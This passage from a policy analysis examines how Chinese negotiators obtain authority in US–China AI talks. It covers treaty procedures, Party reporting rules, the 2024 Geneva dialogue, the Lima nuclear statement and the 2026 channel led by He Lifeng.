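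The MFA has a part in almost every such draft. For an agreement in the name of the People's Republic, the MFA writes the draft itself or with another ministry. For one in the name of the government, another ministry can write the draft but must consult the MFA. This arrangement is nearly as old as the People's Republic. The Government Administration Council (GAC, 1951), then the cabinet, made the foreign ministry responsible for all treaties and agreements with foreign countries.

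The draft then goes to the other ministries with an interest in it for countersigning (*huiqian*). Each ministry either signs or sends back objections. Since ministries are equal in rank, the lead ministry cannot order a reluctant one to sign. It can cut the contested sentence, make it vaguer, or refer the dispute upwards. The first two options are quicker, which may be one reason Chinese positions so often consist of broad principles.

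State Council measures in force since January 2023 also require legal staff in the ministries concerned to review a treaty before anyone signs it, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). If they find a conflict with Chinese law or with China's existing treaty obligations, they must consult the Ministry of Justice.

After that the paper goes up for approval. The 1990 law gives this decision to the State Council and does not mention the Party. But the 2023 measures require ministries to report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before concluding it if it involves vital national interests in fields such as politics, diplomacy, the economy, society and security. An agreement with the United States on the most capable AI models would almost certainly qualify.

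According to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*, the State Council has no body of its own to coordinate foreign affairs, so the report would probably pass through the CFAC's office. Party staff may well do much of the work of reaching a common position, even where the law names the State Council as the decision-maker.

Once the position is approved, the State Council appoints someone to negotiate and sign. For an agreement in the name of the state or the government, this person usually carries "full powers", a document signed by the premier or the foreign minister. A department head such as Sun Xiaobo, the coordinator for AI affairs, would normally need this document, though the premier and the foreign minister do not. It proves only that the holder may act for China, and gives the holder no freedom over the agreement's content.

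Negotiators receive approved wording, which Chinese officials call *koujing*. It might include the points to raise, answers to likely questions, and a fallback in case the other side refuses. Foreign negotiators hear only the lines the delegation chooses to use, so they cannot tell whether it has a fallback. Translation also constrains the delegation, because the Chinese and foreign-language texts of a bilateral treaty are equally authentic under the 1990 law. Changing one English word may alter a Chinese sentence that several ministries have already signed.

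If the talks require "major" changes to an approved draft, the revised draft has to go back to the State Council. A negotiator can presumably move a date or tidy a clause without asking. But the law does not define "major", and a negotiator who guesses wrong has made a concession that nobody in Beijing approved. It is safer to promise to study a proposal and send it to Beijing.

Beijing's reply is unlikely to arrive during the same meeting. The 2023 measures set time limits for opening negotiations, presenting full powers and signing, according to China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* (2022). Senior leaders can no doubt speed up the process when they want a result. But American officials who want an answer to a new idea at the table would do better to send the text weeks in advance, so that the Chinese ministries can debate it before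 their delegation leaves.

The procedure does produce agreements. Chang (2024), in *The Core of Observing the Conclusion of Treaties and Agreements*, reports more than 20,000 bilateral treaties and nearly 500 multilateral ones since the founding of the People's Republic. Chang also says the making of the 2023 measures was hard to follow, because the government published draft rules for comment in 2017, nothing more appeared for five years, and then the State Council issued a text with a different title.

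### Talks without a treaty

The treaty law applies to treaties, agreements and other documents of the same nature. It doesn't cover an exchange of views, and it most likely doesn't cover a press statement that creates no legal duties. American officials might therefore expect their Chinese counterparts to speak more freely in an informal dialogue.

The Party's rules make it unlikely that a ministry negotiator can agree to much without asking Beijing. In 2019, the Communist Party of China issued regulations on requesting instructions and reporting on major matters. They apply to Party organisations and to individual members and officials, whether or not a treaty is involved. A request for instructions (*qingshi*) asks a superior body for guidance or approval, while a report (*baogao*) informs it of something important.

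"Major matters" include important questions outside an official's own authority, as well as questions within it that affect the overall situation and have wide influence. The second category complicates talks on AI. An official from MOST may be free to discuss research risks with an American scientist. But if the conversation turned to limits on Chinese models, the subject would affect industry and security too, and the official would probably have to ask before giving a view.

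Such a request goes to the ministry's Party group, which can pass it to the Central Committee. The minister usually heads the group, so inside the ministry it can be hard to tell whether an instruction comes from the Party or the government.

Under Article 4 of the regulations, officials are to remember that their "authorisation is limited" (*shouquan youxian*). Chinese diplomats have long applied this phrase to their own work. They usually credit it to Zhou Enlai, who was both premier and foreign minister until 1958, though the attribution is hard to document. The phrase means that power over foreign policy belongs to the central leadership, and a diplomat holds only as much of it as a particular task requires. Without instructions on a point, the diplomat has no authority to settle it, even if the answer seems obvious.

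The same article also tells officials to take responsibility for decisions that are properly theirs. In principle, an official who refers every detail to superiors is at fault as well. But an official probably risks much less by asking too often, which may irritate a superior, than by making an unapproved concession to the United States, which could end a career.

### Agreements in a ministry's own name

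The main exception is Article 5 of the treaty procedure law, which lets a ministry decide by itself, or after consulting the MFA, to negotiate and sign an agreement in its own name on matters within its powers. The minister appoints the representative and signs the letter of authorisation, and the ministry afterwards registers the agreement with the MFA. If the subject raises major issues or falls within another ministry's powers, the decision goes to the State Council.

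Ministries sign many documents. Chang counted as many as 64 from Xi's visit to France, Serbia and Hungary in May 2024, ranging from treaty-level texts to memorandums and letters of intent between individual agencies. These documents are weak evidence that ministries can act independently, because officials prepare them for a leader's visit, when everyone involved knows the leadership wants results.

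For AI, the exception is best suited to modest technical cooperation. MOST kept responsibility for international scientific cooperation in the 2023 reform, so it could plausibly sign an agreement with an American research agency to hold joint workshops on testing methods. The CAC could perhaps agree to exchange published standards with a foreign regulator. Neither could use the exception to promise that Chinese companies would delay a model, since that would affect industrial policy and probably count as a major issue.

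The law also allows a middle option for agreements in the government's name that concern a specific line of business. The State Council can consent to the agreement and let the responsible ministry approve the Chinese draft. For example, the leadership could endorse technical cooperation on AI security and leave a specialist agency to settle the text. The agency would have more freedom than usual, but the State Council would first have to judge the subject narrow enough.

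### A hypothetical offer: notice before release

Suppose the United States proposed that each government notify the other before a company in its country releases a model above a set level of capability. This proposal is hypothetical. The table lists who would have to agree to it, inferred from the powers of each body.

| Part of the proposal | Who would probably have to agree |
|---|---|
| Welcoming the aim and agreeing to discuss it | MFA, if its instructions allow |
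| A diplomatic contact point for notices | MFA |
| The capability level that triggers a notice | CAC and the industry ministry, with advice from technical bodies; probably the NDRC |
| A duty on companies to tell the government | CAC, industry ministry and NDRC, with State Council approval |
| Details of what a model can do | The same agencies, plus the state security and public security ministries; probably a Party commission |
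| Models built for the armed forces | Central Military Commission |
| A waiting period before release | The top leadership, probably through a Party commission |

On the first day, the MFA's negotiator could welcome efforts to reduce misunderstanding, ask how the system would work and offer to receive a written text. The negotiator might also accept a contact point if existing instructions covered one. But a contact point has little value until another agency has a reason to send it information.

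Choosing the capability level would be harder. The AI safety framework that the CAC's standards committee helped write has included a system for grading risks since its second version. The Asia Society suggests using it as a reference for technical talks, but the two sides would still need to agree on a test, including its tasks, pass marks and ways to stop a company from hiding what its model can do. The MFA cannot judge such proposals, so its negotiator could not safely improvise on them.

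American negotiators would also have difficulties. Under an executive order of June 2026, US security agencies are developing a classified benchmark for deciding which models need special attention. The benchmark is classified because its threshold could reveal what the government knows about offensive and defensive cyber operations. An American negotiator could hardly share it with Beijing, so the two countries might have to create a separate public threshold for the agreement.

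The CAC could probably share that a company had filed a new service, if the leadership told it to. But companies file only services for the Chinese public, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally or sell it only to businesses without filing it. Covering those cases would require a new rule, and the industry ministry and the NDRC would want a say.

Security officials would object most strongly to sharing details. A notice that a model could find flaws in power-grid software would show Washington what Chinese laboratories had achieved. Even the release date could be sensitive if it revealed a lead or a delay. The two security ministries would probably want such information removed, and the Central National Security Commission could support them. The final notice might contain only the developer's name and a planned release date.

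A waiting period before model releases would raise the largest political question. The June 2026 order encourages American developers to give the US government access to certain models up to 30 days before release, though the companies can refuse. If Washington asked for a similar period before Chinese releases, China's leaders would have to weigh the lower risk against losing time to commercial competitors. The NDRC and the CAC might well give them opposite advice.

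The deal's legal form would also affect who has to approve it. A political understanding might need only Party and government approval. The legislature's standing committee would have to ratify a binding agreement with provisions that differed from Chinese law. If the two countries wanted to open a multilateral version, the MFA would also have to ask the Hong Kong and Macao governments for comments, under the rules China Justice Observer describes.

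The capability level would soon need updating, because a threshold that covers only the strongest models today may cover ordinary ones a year later. Under the 1990 law, changes to a treaty follow a procedure comparable to the one for concluding it. Negotiators could avoid this by asking in advance for permission to let a technical group revise the threshold within fixed limits. Without that permission, each revision might need another round of ministry review.

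Washington would therefore probably get further by breaking the proposal into parts. The MFA could take a contact point to the leadership while the CAC and the industry ministry worked on the threshold. If all the parts depended on one another, a strong objection from any one agency could hold up everything. If the proposal were split, though, Beijing could accept the contact point and never return to the rest.

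### How American negotiators get permission

All governments limit what their negotiators may promise. Under the Circular 175 procedure in the United States, officials need authority from the State Department before they negotiate or conclude an international agreement. They submit a request with a legal analysis, and the offices and agencies concerned review it. Other departments have to consult the State Department before signing international agreements. American negotiators may therefore also have to check with Washington when they hear a new idea during talks.

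Congress adds another check. Bradley explains in *Introductory Note to Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act* that the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. American presidents also make many international agreements without this vote. In December 2022, Congress tightened the rules on reporting and publishing international agreements. The changes took effect in September 2023, and the State Department implemented them that October through *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements*.

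An AI dialogue might avoid some of these checks by producing a political statement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a document with political or moral weight is not an international agreement unless the parties intend it to be legally binding. The Code cites the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, as an example of a non-binding document. The 2022 reforms extended the reporting system to some important non-binding documents, so an understanding on AI could still be reported to Congress.

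The Americans would also struggle to carry out the hypothetical notification deal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing advanced models, relies on voluntary arrangements with companies and cannot block a release. The Asia Society finds that no single US institution clearly controls model evaluation, release decisions and talks with China. An American negotiator might be allowed to offer advance notice but have no power to make a company provide it.

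### Bargaining with an approver out of sight

Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, described this common problem in 1988 as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other at one level and with the people at home whose approval they need at the other. Putnam called the range of deals that could win approval at home the "win-set", and an agreement is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it can also give negotiators leverage, because they can truthfully say that a larger concession would be rejected at home.

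Countersigning in Beijing is bargaining of this kind. When the CAC removes a sentence from the MFA's draft, it narrows the range of deals that China can accept. Putnam's chief negotiator takes part at both levels, but a Chinese department head may leave the domestic bargaining once the paper goes to more senior officials. The head then presents the result abroad, perhaps without knowing which objections shaped it or how strongly anyone held them. Many mid-level American negotiators are in a similar position.

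China differs from the United States mainly in how little foreigners can see of its approval process. An American negotiator who blames the Senate can point to named senators, past votes and public hearings. Disputes inside the administration also reach the newspapers. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. The episode soon became public, so Chinese diplomats could learn how little protection the centre had. American diplomats have no comparable way to find out whether the CAC or the security ministries blocked a Chinese answer.

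The statement "Beijing will not accept this" is therefore hard to interpret. The leadership may have rejected the idea, one ministry may have refused to sign, or the negotiator may not have asked yet. Another concession might not help if the leadership has rejected the idea, while the Americans might only need to wait if the negotiator has not asked. This uncertainty can help China, since the Americans may offer more to get an answer. It can also end a workable proposal if they mistake a delay for a refusal.

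The people who decide China's position often don't attend the talks. American delegations can include White House staff who helped set the US position. Chinese delegations can include commission staff, either openly, as at Geneva, or under the name of the ministry or agency that houses the commission's office. But these staff can usually pass on a question more easily than they can change the answer, because the leaders who sit on the commissions remain in Beijing.

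Chinese negotiators also have a stronger personal reason to be careful than their American counterparts. The Communist Party of China treats requesting instructions and reporting as an important matter of political discipline, and its penalties for breaking discipline run from a warning to expulsion from the Party. American officials can lose their jobs for exceeding their instructions, or for political reasons unrelated to their work, but in China an unauthorised concession can also look like disloyalty to the leadership. The Party does not disclose how often it punishes negotiators for this, but few superiors would blame one who kept to the approved wording and let a good offer pass.

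## What did the 2024 Geneva talks show about the delegation's authority?

The Chinese delegation at Geneva in May 2024 could describe China's AI policies, repeat its positions on global governance and protest against US technology restrictions. It is not known whether the delegation could have agreed to anything, because neither government has disclosed a proposal that would have tested this. The two countries made their only AI commitment of that year six months later, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to it themselves.

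### How the leaders agreed to talk

When Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, both affirmed that government experts should meet to address the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Officials had been working towards such a meeting for months, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

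Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and Wang Yi authorised the talks and were convinced in principle that the US and China had to cooperate on AI, according to The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). But he thought they felt much less urgency than Washington did and expected a long process.

The two sides had agreed on an undemanding agenda. Shortly before the talks, Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) described it as an exchange of views on AI's technological risks, global governance and other issues that concerned either side.

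The United States had also set tight limits on the talks. TechCentral reported that a US official told reporters the talks were not meant to promote technical collaboration or joint research, and that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation". US officials also said they expected no concrete agreements, according to the Global Times article *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024).

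### Who took part

The two sides talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials each, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House National Security Council (NSC), led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the MFA's North American and Oceanian department, led the Chinese side.

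Both governments listed the Chinese bodies in the same order: the MFA, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, the industry ministry and, last, the office of the CFAC. The order probably reflects each body's role at the meeting, with the host ministry first and the Party office attending in support. It can't reflect political authority, since the CFAC directs the MFA.

The CFAC's office, its permanent staff, took part in the talks, but neither government gave the name or rank of the office's representative. Sheehan still considers the listing notable because China has historically used state bodies for most diplomacy. The listing shows that Beijing was willing to acknowledge a Party role in the talks. It also suggests that the office wanted its own account of the meeting, although Wang Yi, who heads both the office and the Foreign Ministry, would have received the ministry's report anyway.

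The office's presence is not evidence that the delegation could make decisions, since its staff advise leaders who had stayed in Beijing.

Neither government listed its defence ministry or armed forces among its participants. Yet The Japan Times reports that both delegations stressed a shared desire to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. The Chinese diplomats could express that concern, but nobody on the list represented the Central Military Commission, which commands China's nuclear forces.

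### What each side raised

The governments published separate accounts the next day, as AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (2024) reported. The table compares the White House statement with the Chinese account that Geopolitechs translated.

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy to bring benefits | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair |
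| International rules | Continue building global consensus | Give the UN the main role; form a global framework and standards with broad support |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions and pressure on China in AI |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the leaders agreed in San Francisco |

Each account omits the other side's complaint. The White House did not specify what misuse it meant, but Geopolitechs thinks it was probably surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) notes that American politicians had also raised the possible use of deepfakes to spread political disinformation abroad.

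The points China made at the talks were existing policy. Beijing had already called for a central UN role and rules with broad support in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. This suggests that the delegation kept to approved positions. However, the published account also had to be approved, so it would probably look the same if the negotiators had gone further in private.

Four American attendees told The Times that the US delegation arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Those hopes are hard to reconcile with what US officials had told reporters beforehand. Perhaps the delegation expected a serious discussion of the risks but not an agreement.

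Sullivan gave The Times two reasons for the Chinese response. He said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap, and that they found talk of extreme risks abstract because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely and that some despair of catching up. But this evidence concerns engineers, and much of it dates from 2026, so it is a weak guide to what officials believed in 2024.

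Others blame Beijing's choice of officials. Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations under Biden according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, said China had limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency. Singer (2026) similarly writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

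Taken literally, Doshi's complaint is wrong, because both governments listed MOST, the CAC and the industry ministry among the participants. But the MFA may have done most of the talking, or the other agencies may have sent staff from their international departments. Outsiders can't tell without the participants' names. Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing wanted the new dialogue to be technical, not political, so its approach may have changed since 2024.

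All these accounts come from the American side. None of them describes a Chinese official turning down a specific proposal for lack of instructions.

### Why no second round followed

According to Geopolitechs, the two governments agreed to a second meeting that never took place. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes a two-year freeze in formal talks on AI risk, which the two countries' leaders agreed to end in May 2026.

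The change of US administration explains most of that gap. Sullivan told The Times that he had urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they did not seem very interested. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) reports that, as of April 2025, the new administration had not said whether it would continue the dialogue.

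But Biden remained in office for eight months after Geneva, so the transition alone does not explain why the two sides did not meet again in 2024. With a US election approaching, Beijing had a reason to wait and see who would win. If Chinese leaders expected a long process, they would also have been in no hurry. No participant has confirmed either explanation.

The Asia Society argues that the talks ended with the presidential transition mainly because generalist diplomats and NSC staff ran them. A permanent technical agency might have kept up some contact with its Chinese counterpart, but it could hardly have continued an official dialogue that the new White House did not want, so Sullivan's explanation seems stronger.

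Wider disputes have halted other US–China dialogues. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that Beijing suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, warned soon after Geneva that AI talks could not be fully insulated from the rest of the relationship. But neither Sullivan nor the Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva channel to such a dispute.

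### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement.

As quoted, the commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it does not rule out AI in other functions, such as early warning or communications. The Times describes it more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. According to AI Safety in China, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao has called a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

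Even this sentence took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan (2026) in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. Beijing was sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals in general. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would openly differ from Moscow by accepting it.

By Sullivan's timeline, work on the nuclear commitment began by about the time of the Woodside summit, some six months before the Geneva talks. The Diplomat noted in the month of the talks that the United States had already pledged to keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons, while China had still not taken a public position.

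No published account identifies who drafted the wording in Beijing or who approved it. The subject suggests approval came from very high up. The CFAC would handle a public difference with Russia, and the Central Military Commission would handle questions about nuclear weapons. Judging by those duties, staff from both bodies probably reviewed the sentence before Xi agreed to it.

The Lima statement was probably easier for China to accept because it limited neither country's arsenal and required no inspections. RSIS cites an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in early 2024, against 3,708 in the US stockpile. Kimmel thinks Beijing would rather race for nuclear parity than negotiate limits while it has fewer warheads.

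AI Safety in China credits the May dialogue in Geneva with producing the nuclear agreement. But Sullivan describes the Geneva talks separately and says they had no significant results, though the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work. His account is more convincing because his own administration organised the talks, which gave him reason to credit them with more.

The wording was more likely settled in one of two other channels than in Geneva, though the Geneva talks may have helped by confirming that both sides worried about the same danger. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, mentions a 2024 working group on nuclear command and control but does not say who belonged to it or when it met. Sullivan described the other channel, intensive diplomacy with his counterpart Wang Yi, in an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Wang could take a proposed sentence to Xi through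 the CFAC's office, whereas Yang Tao had no such access.

### Weighing the explanations for Geneva

The dispute over export controls is the best-documented reason the talks produced so little. The Chinese account and the American attendees agree that Beijing's delegation raised the controls, which Washington had ruled out negotiating. Reuters had also reported that month that the Biden administration was planning new restrictions to keep advanced American AI models from China, which must have increased Chinese suspicion. Singer says the Chinese side wanted relief from the controls and implies that Washington rejected a trade of "chips for safety" in 2024. But the controls were still in force when Xi agreed to the Lima statement, so they did not prevent every agreement on AI.

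The Asia Society's claim that generalists on both sides held the talks back is harder to judge. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts. Chhabra and Center specialised in technology policy, which is different from testing AI models, so Singer and the Asia Society may be using different standards of expertise. The official lists can't settle the question because they mostly name institutions.

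The Asia Society argues more broadly that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the power to regulate them or make political decisions, while the people with that power often lack the knowledge. In April 2024, for instance, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories began assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. They belong to the Department of Energy, which does not appear on the US delegation list for the Geneva talks a month later.

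The gap is real, but it probably mattered little at Geneva. The Asia Society uses it mainly to explain why political will fails to turn into practical cooperation. The Chinese side had little political will at Geneva, and the delegations agreed on nothing that anyone would have had to carry out. The theory fits the Lima statement better. Nobody had to test a model to decide that humans should control nuclear weapons, so the leaders could use their authority without much technical help, whereas a deal on model testing would need both authority and technical help.

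It is also plausible that the Chinese delegation had a narrow mandate, given the rules on when officials must ask for instructions. But a delegation that was not allowed to discuss extreme risks in depth would have behaved much like one that did not take them seriously. Sullivan's account points towards a lack of interest in those risks. The two explanations may be connected, since leaders who felt little urgency had no reason to give their negotiators room to bargain.

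The Americans had a narrow mandate too, so a Chinese delegation with wider authority might not have achieved much more.

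## Does the 2026 channel under He Lifeng carry more authority?

He Lifeng, who leads the Chinese side of the 2026 AI dialogue, is much more senior than China's lead at the Geneva talks, but his power is mostly over economic policy. As a vice-premier who runs a Party commission's office, he can take a proposal on chips or trade to Xi Jinping. Other leaders are responsible for model testing, cyber security and military AI, and Xi and Donald Trump settled the year's main AI agreements themselves. The two governments promised another round of the dialogue for November, but by early December there was no public report that it had taken place.

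### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Xinhua report gives no date, agenda or lead agency for the dialogue. The Asia Society noted that Beijing had announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no statement of its own.

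US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more forthcoming, ranking the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to AI Safety in China. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

Economic officials seem to have been involved on both sides from early on. Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, reportedly helped prepare the dialogue for China. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations, and the Asia Society says the AI dialogue grew out of those. The Treasury has not usually had a major role in US AI policy, and the Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to be stretched.

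The start of the talks slipped by months. In July, Reuters' sources expected them in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told Reuters that the two sides might use a first meeting to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

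As late as 4 September, Beijing may not have decided who would lead its side of the talks. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, cited an anonymous source who expected He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in protocol, to lead but thought Beijing might consider Ding Xuexiang instead. Ding chairs the CSTC and would have been the more natural choice for talks about technology. Beijing probably picked He Lifeng because Washington had picked Bessent, so the choice is weak evidence that China sees AI safety as an economic question.

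The first exchange was in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the eighth round of trade consultations. He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. Four days later, a spokesman for the Ministry of Commerce called the exchange the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it "under" the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The spokesman was presumably counting only talks within that mechanism, since the Geneva meeting was two years earlier.

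Neither Chinese report names an official from the CAC, MOST or any other agency that works on AI. Such officials may have attended, since Chen's source had thought the science minister, Yin Hejun, might take part in the dialogue. It is also unknown how long the two sides discussed AI, whereas in Geneva they spent seven hours on AI alone.

### The September agreement and the November round

At the end of Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House made the American announcement late that Friday night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

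The incident channel is the best evidence that the talks between He Lifeng and Bessent carry some authority. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had focused on it in the meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before. Trump and Xi adopted it within a week. But a channel without rules requires little of either country, and officials may have settled most of it before New York.

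Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been very tight, so the two countries planned to discuss specific problems in November. The remark appears in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to Chinese state media.

On 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

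It is unclear whether officials held a separate round in November. Two days before the summit, the governments had still not announced a date for one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* still described the next dialogue as set for November and did not mention a meeting. There is no report of a session, so there is no list of who attended.

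Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised round, or they may have missed the date. BigGo Finance reported that the trade council Trump and Xi agreed on in May did hold its first meeting, on 13 November. Tariff cuts may have been more urgent for both sides, or easier to prepare because the officials in charge already knew the subject and had the power to negotiate on it.

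### What a vice-premier can do

Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva, headed one department in the MFA. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and outranks every minister whose agreement an economic deal would need. As head of the economic commission's office, He Lifeng also helps prepare the papers that Xi sees. If Bessent made an unexpected offer on chips, a reply might take only days, whereas a department head would have had to send the question up through several layers.

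He Lifeng also deals with Bessent regularly. The two spoke by video in July about recent American trade curbs, and they can raise AI again whenever they discuss tariffs. The Geneva delegations had no other business together, which made it easier for their dialogue to lapse.

Trade talks also give both sides more to bargain with. In Geneva, the Chinese side complained about export controls to Americans who were not authorized to negotiate on them. He Lifeng and Bessent could in theory link a Chinese step on AI safety to an American one on trade.

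Bessent may not be able to deliver the concession China wants most, easier access to advanced AI chips, because the Commerce Department runs export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the department tightened limits on China's access to these chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent had openly disagreed with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent played down the differences after the summit and said the administration would follow Trump's instructions.

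High rank does not necessarily give a negotiator a wide mandate. Even a vice-premier needs the leadership to approve his position on a major question, and the public record does not show how much freedom He Lifeng had in New York. A senior negotiator can get a mandate changed more easily but may have less room to experiment, because the other side will treat any remark by a Politburo member as China's official view, while a department head can float an idea that Beijing later drops.

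Holding AI talks within the trade mechanism also carries a risk, because they could stop if the trade truce broke down. The truce expires in January 2027. BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed to maintain it, but according to AsiaOne, its survival seems to depend on another Trump–Xi meeting in Miami in mid-December.

The September agreement may have reduced this risk by giving the AI dialogue its own name, but neither government has said whether the dialogue is still part of the trade consultations or who will chair it for China. He Lifeng led the New York talks, so the usual assumption that he will lead the next round is reasonable, but it has not been publicly confirmed.

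### Testing, cyber security and the military

Bessent wants the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China would need the CAC's help to do this. He Lifeng could request that help but not insist on it, because the agency answers to Cai Qi, who outranks him.

Cyber security would be harder. According to Chen, Washington wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed attacks and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. Some of this is close to He Lifeng's field because it concerns what companies do. But the state security and public security ministries, which do not report to him, would want to decide what information could leave the country.

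The American agenda would have made those ministries more wary. US officials also planned to complain that Chinese companies had trained their models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation, and they worried that a future Chinese model could match Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a system for sharing information about attacks would also help Washington judge how close China was to building such a model.

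He Lifeng has no known authority over military AI, which falls under the Central Military Commission. Bessent has no military role either, but he announced a US–China understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting. The subject could come up there because both countries' commanders-in-chief were present. If Xi did agree to something, the agreement would reflect his own authority rather than He Lifeng's.

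The Asia Society expects a process of at least one or two years, in which expert bodies discuss how to evaluate models while political and security institutions oversee their work. He Lifeng would fit this process as a political sponsor who could keep the dialogue going, tell Xi what Washington wanted, and help persuade other leaders to send their specialists. The specialists would still need instructions from their own superiors, and neither government has announced a working group.

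### "Ask the competent authorities"

On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the MFA when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking China's competent authorities (*zhuguan bumen*, the department or departments in charge), according to Beijing Daily.

A month earlier, on 7 September, a reporter asked Mao to confirm that AI talks were coming, and she said only that the two sides were in communication on the subject, China News Service reported. Both answers were evasive, but in October she also implied that another part of the government was responsible.

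The obvious candidate is the Ministry of Commerce, whose spokesman had described the New York exchange two weeks earlier and promised to stay in touch with Washington through the trade mechanism. Mao could also have meant the NDRC or the team around He Lifeng. The Chinese phrase can be singular or plural, so more than one agency may have been in charge.

There are more mundane explanations for why Mao sent the reporter elsewhere. The governments may not have chosen a date, in which case she was politely avoiding the question. She may also have lacked approved wording, which spokespeople need as much as negotiators do.

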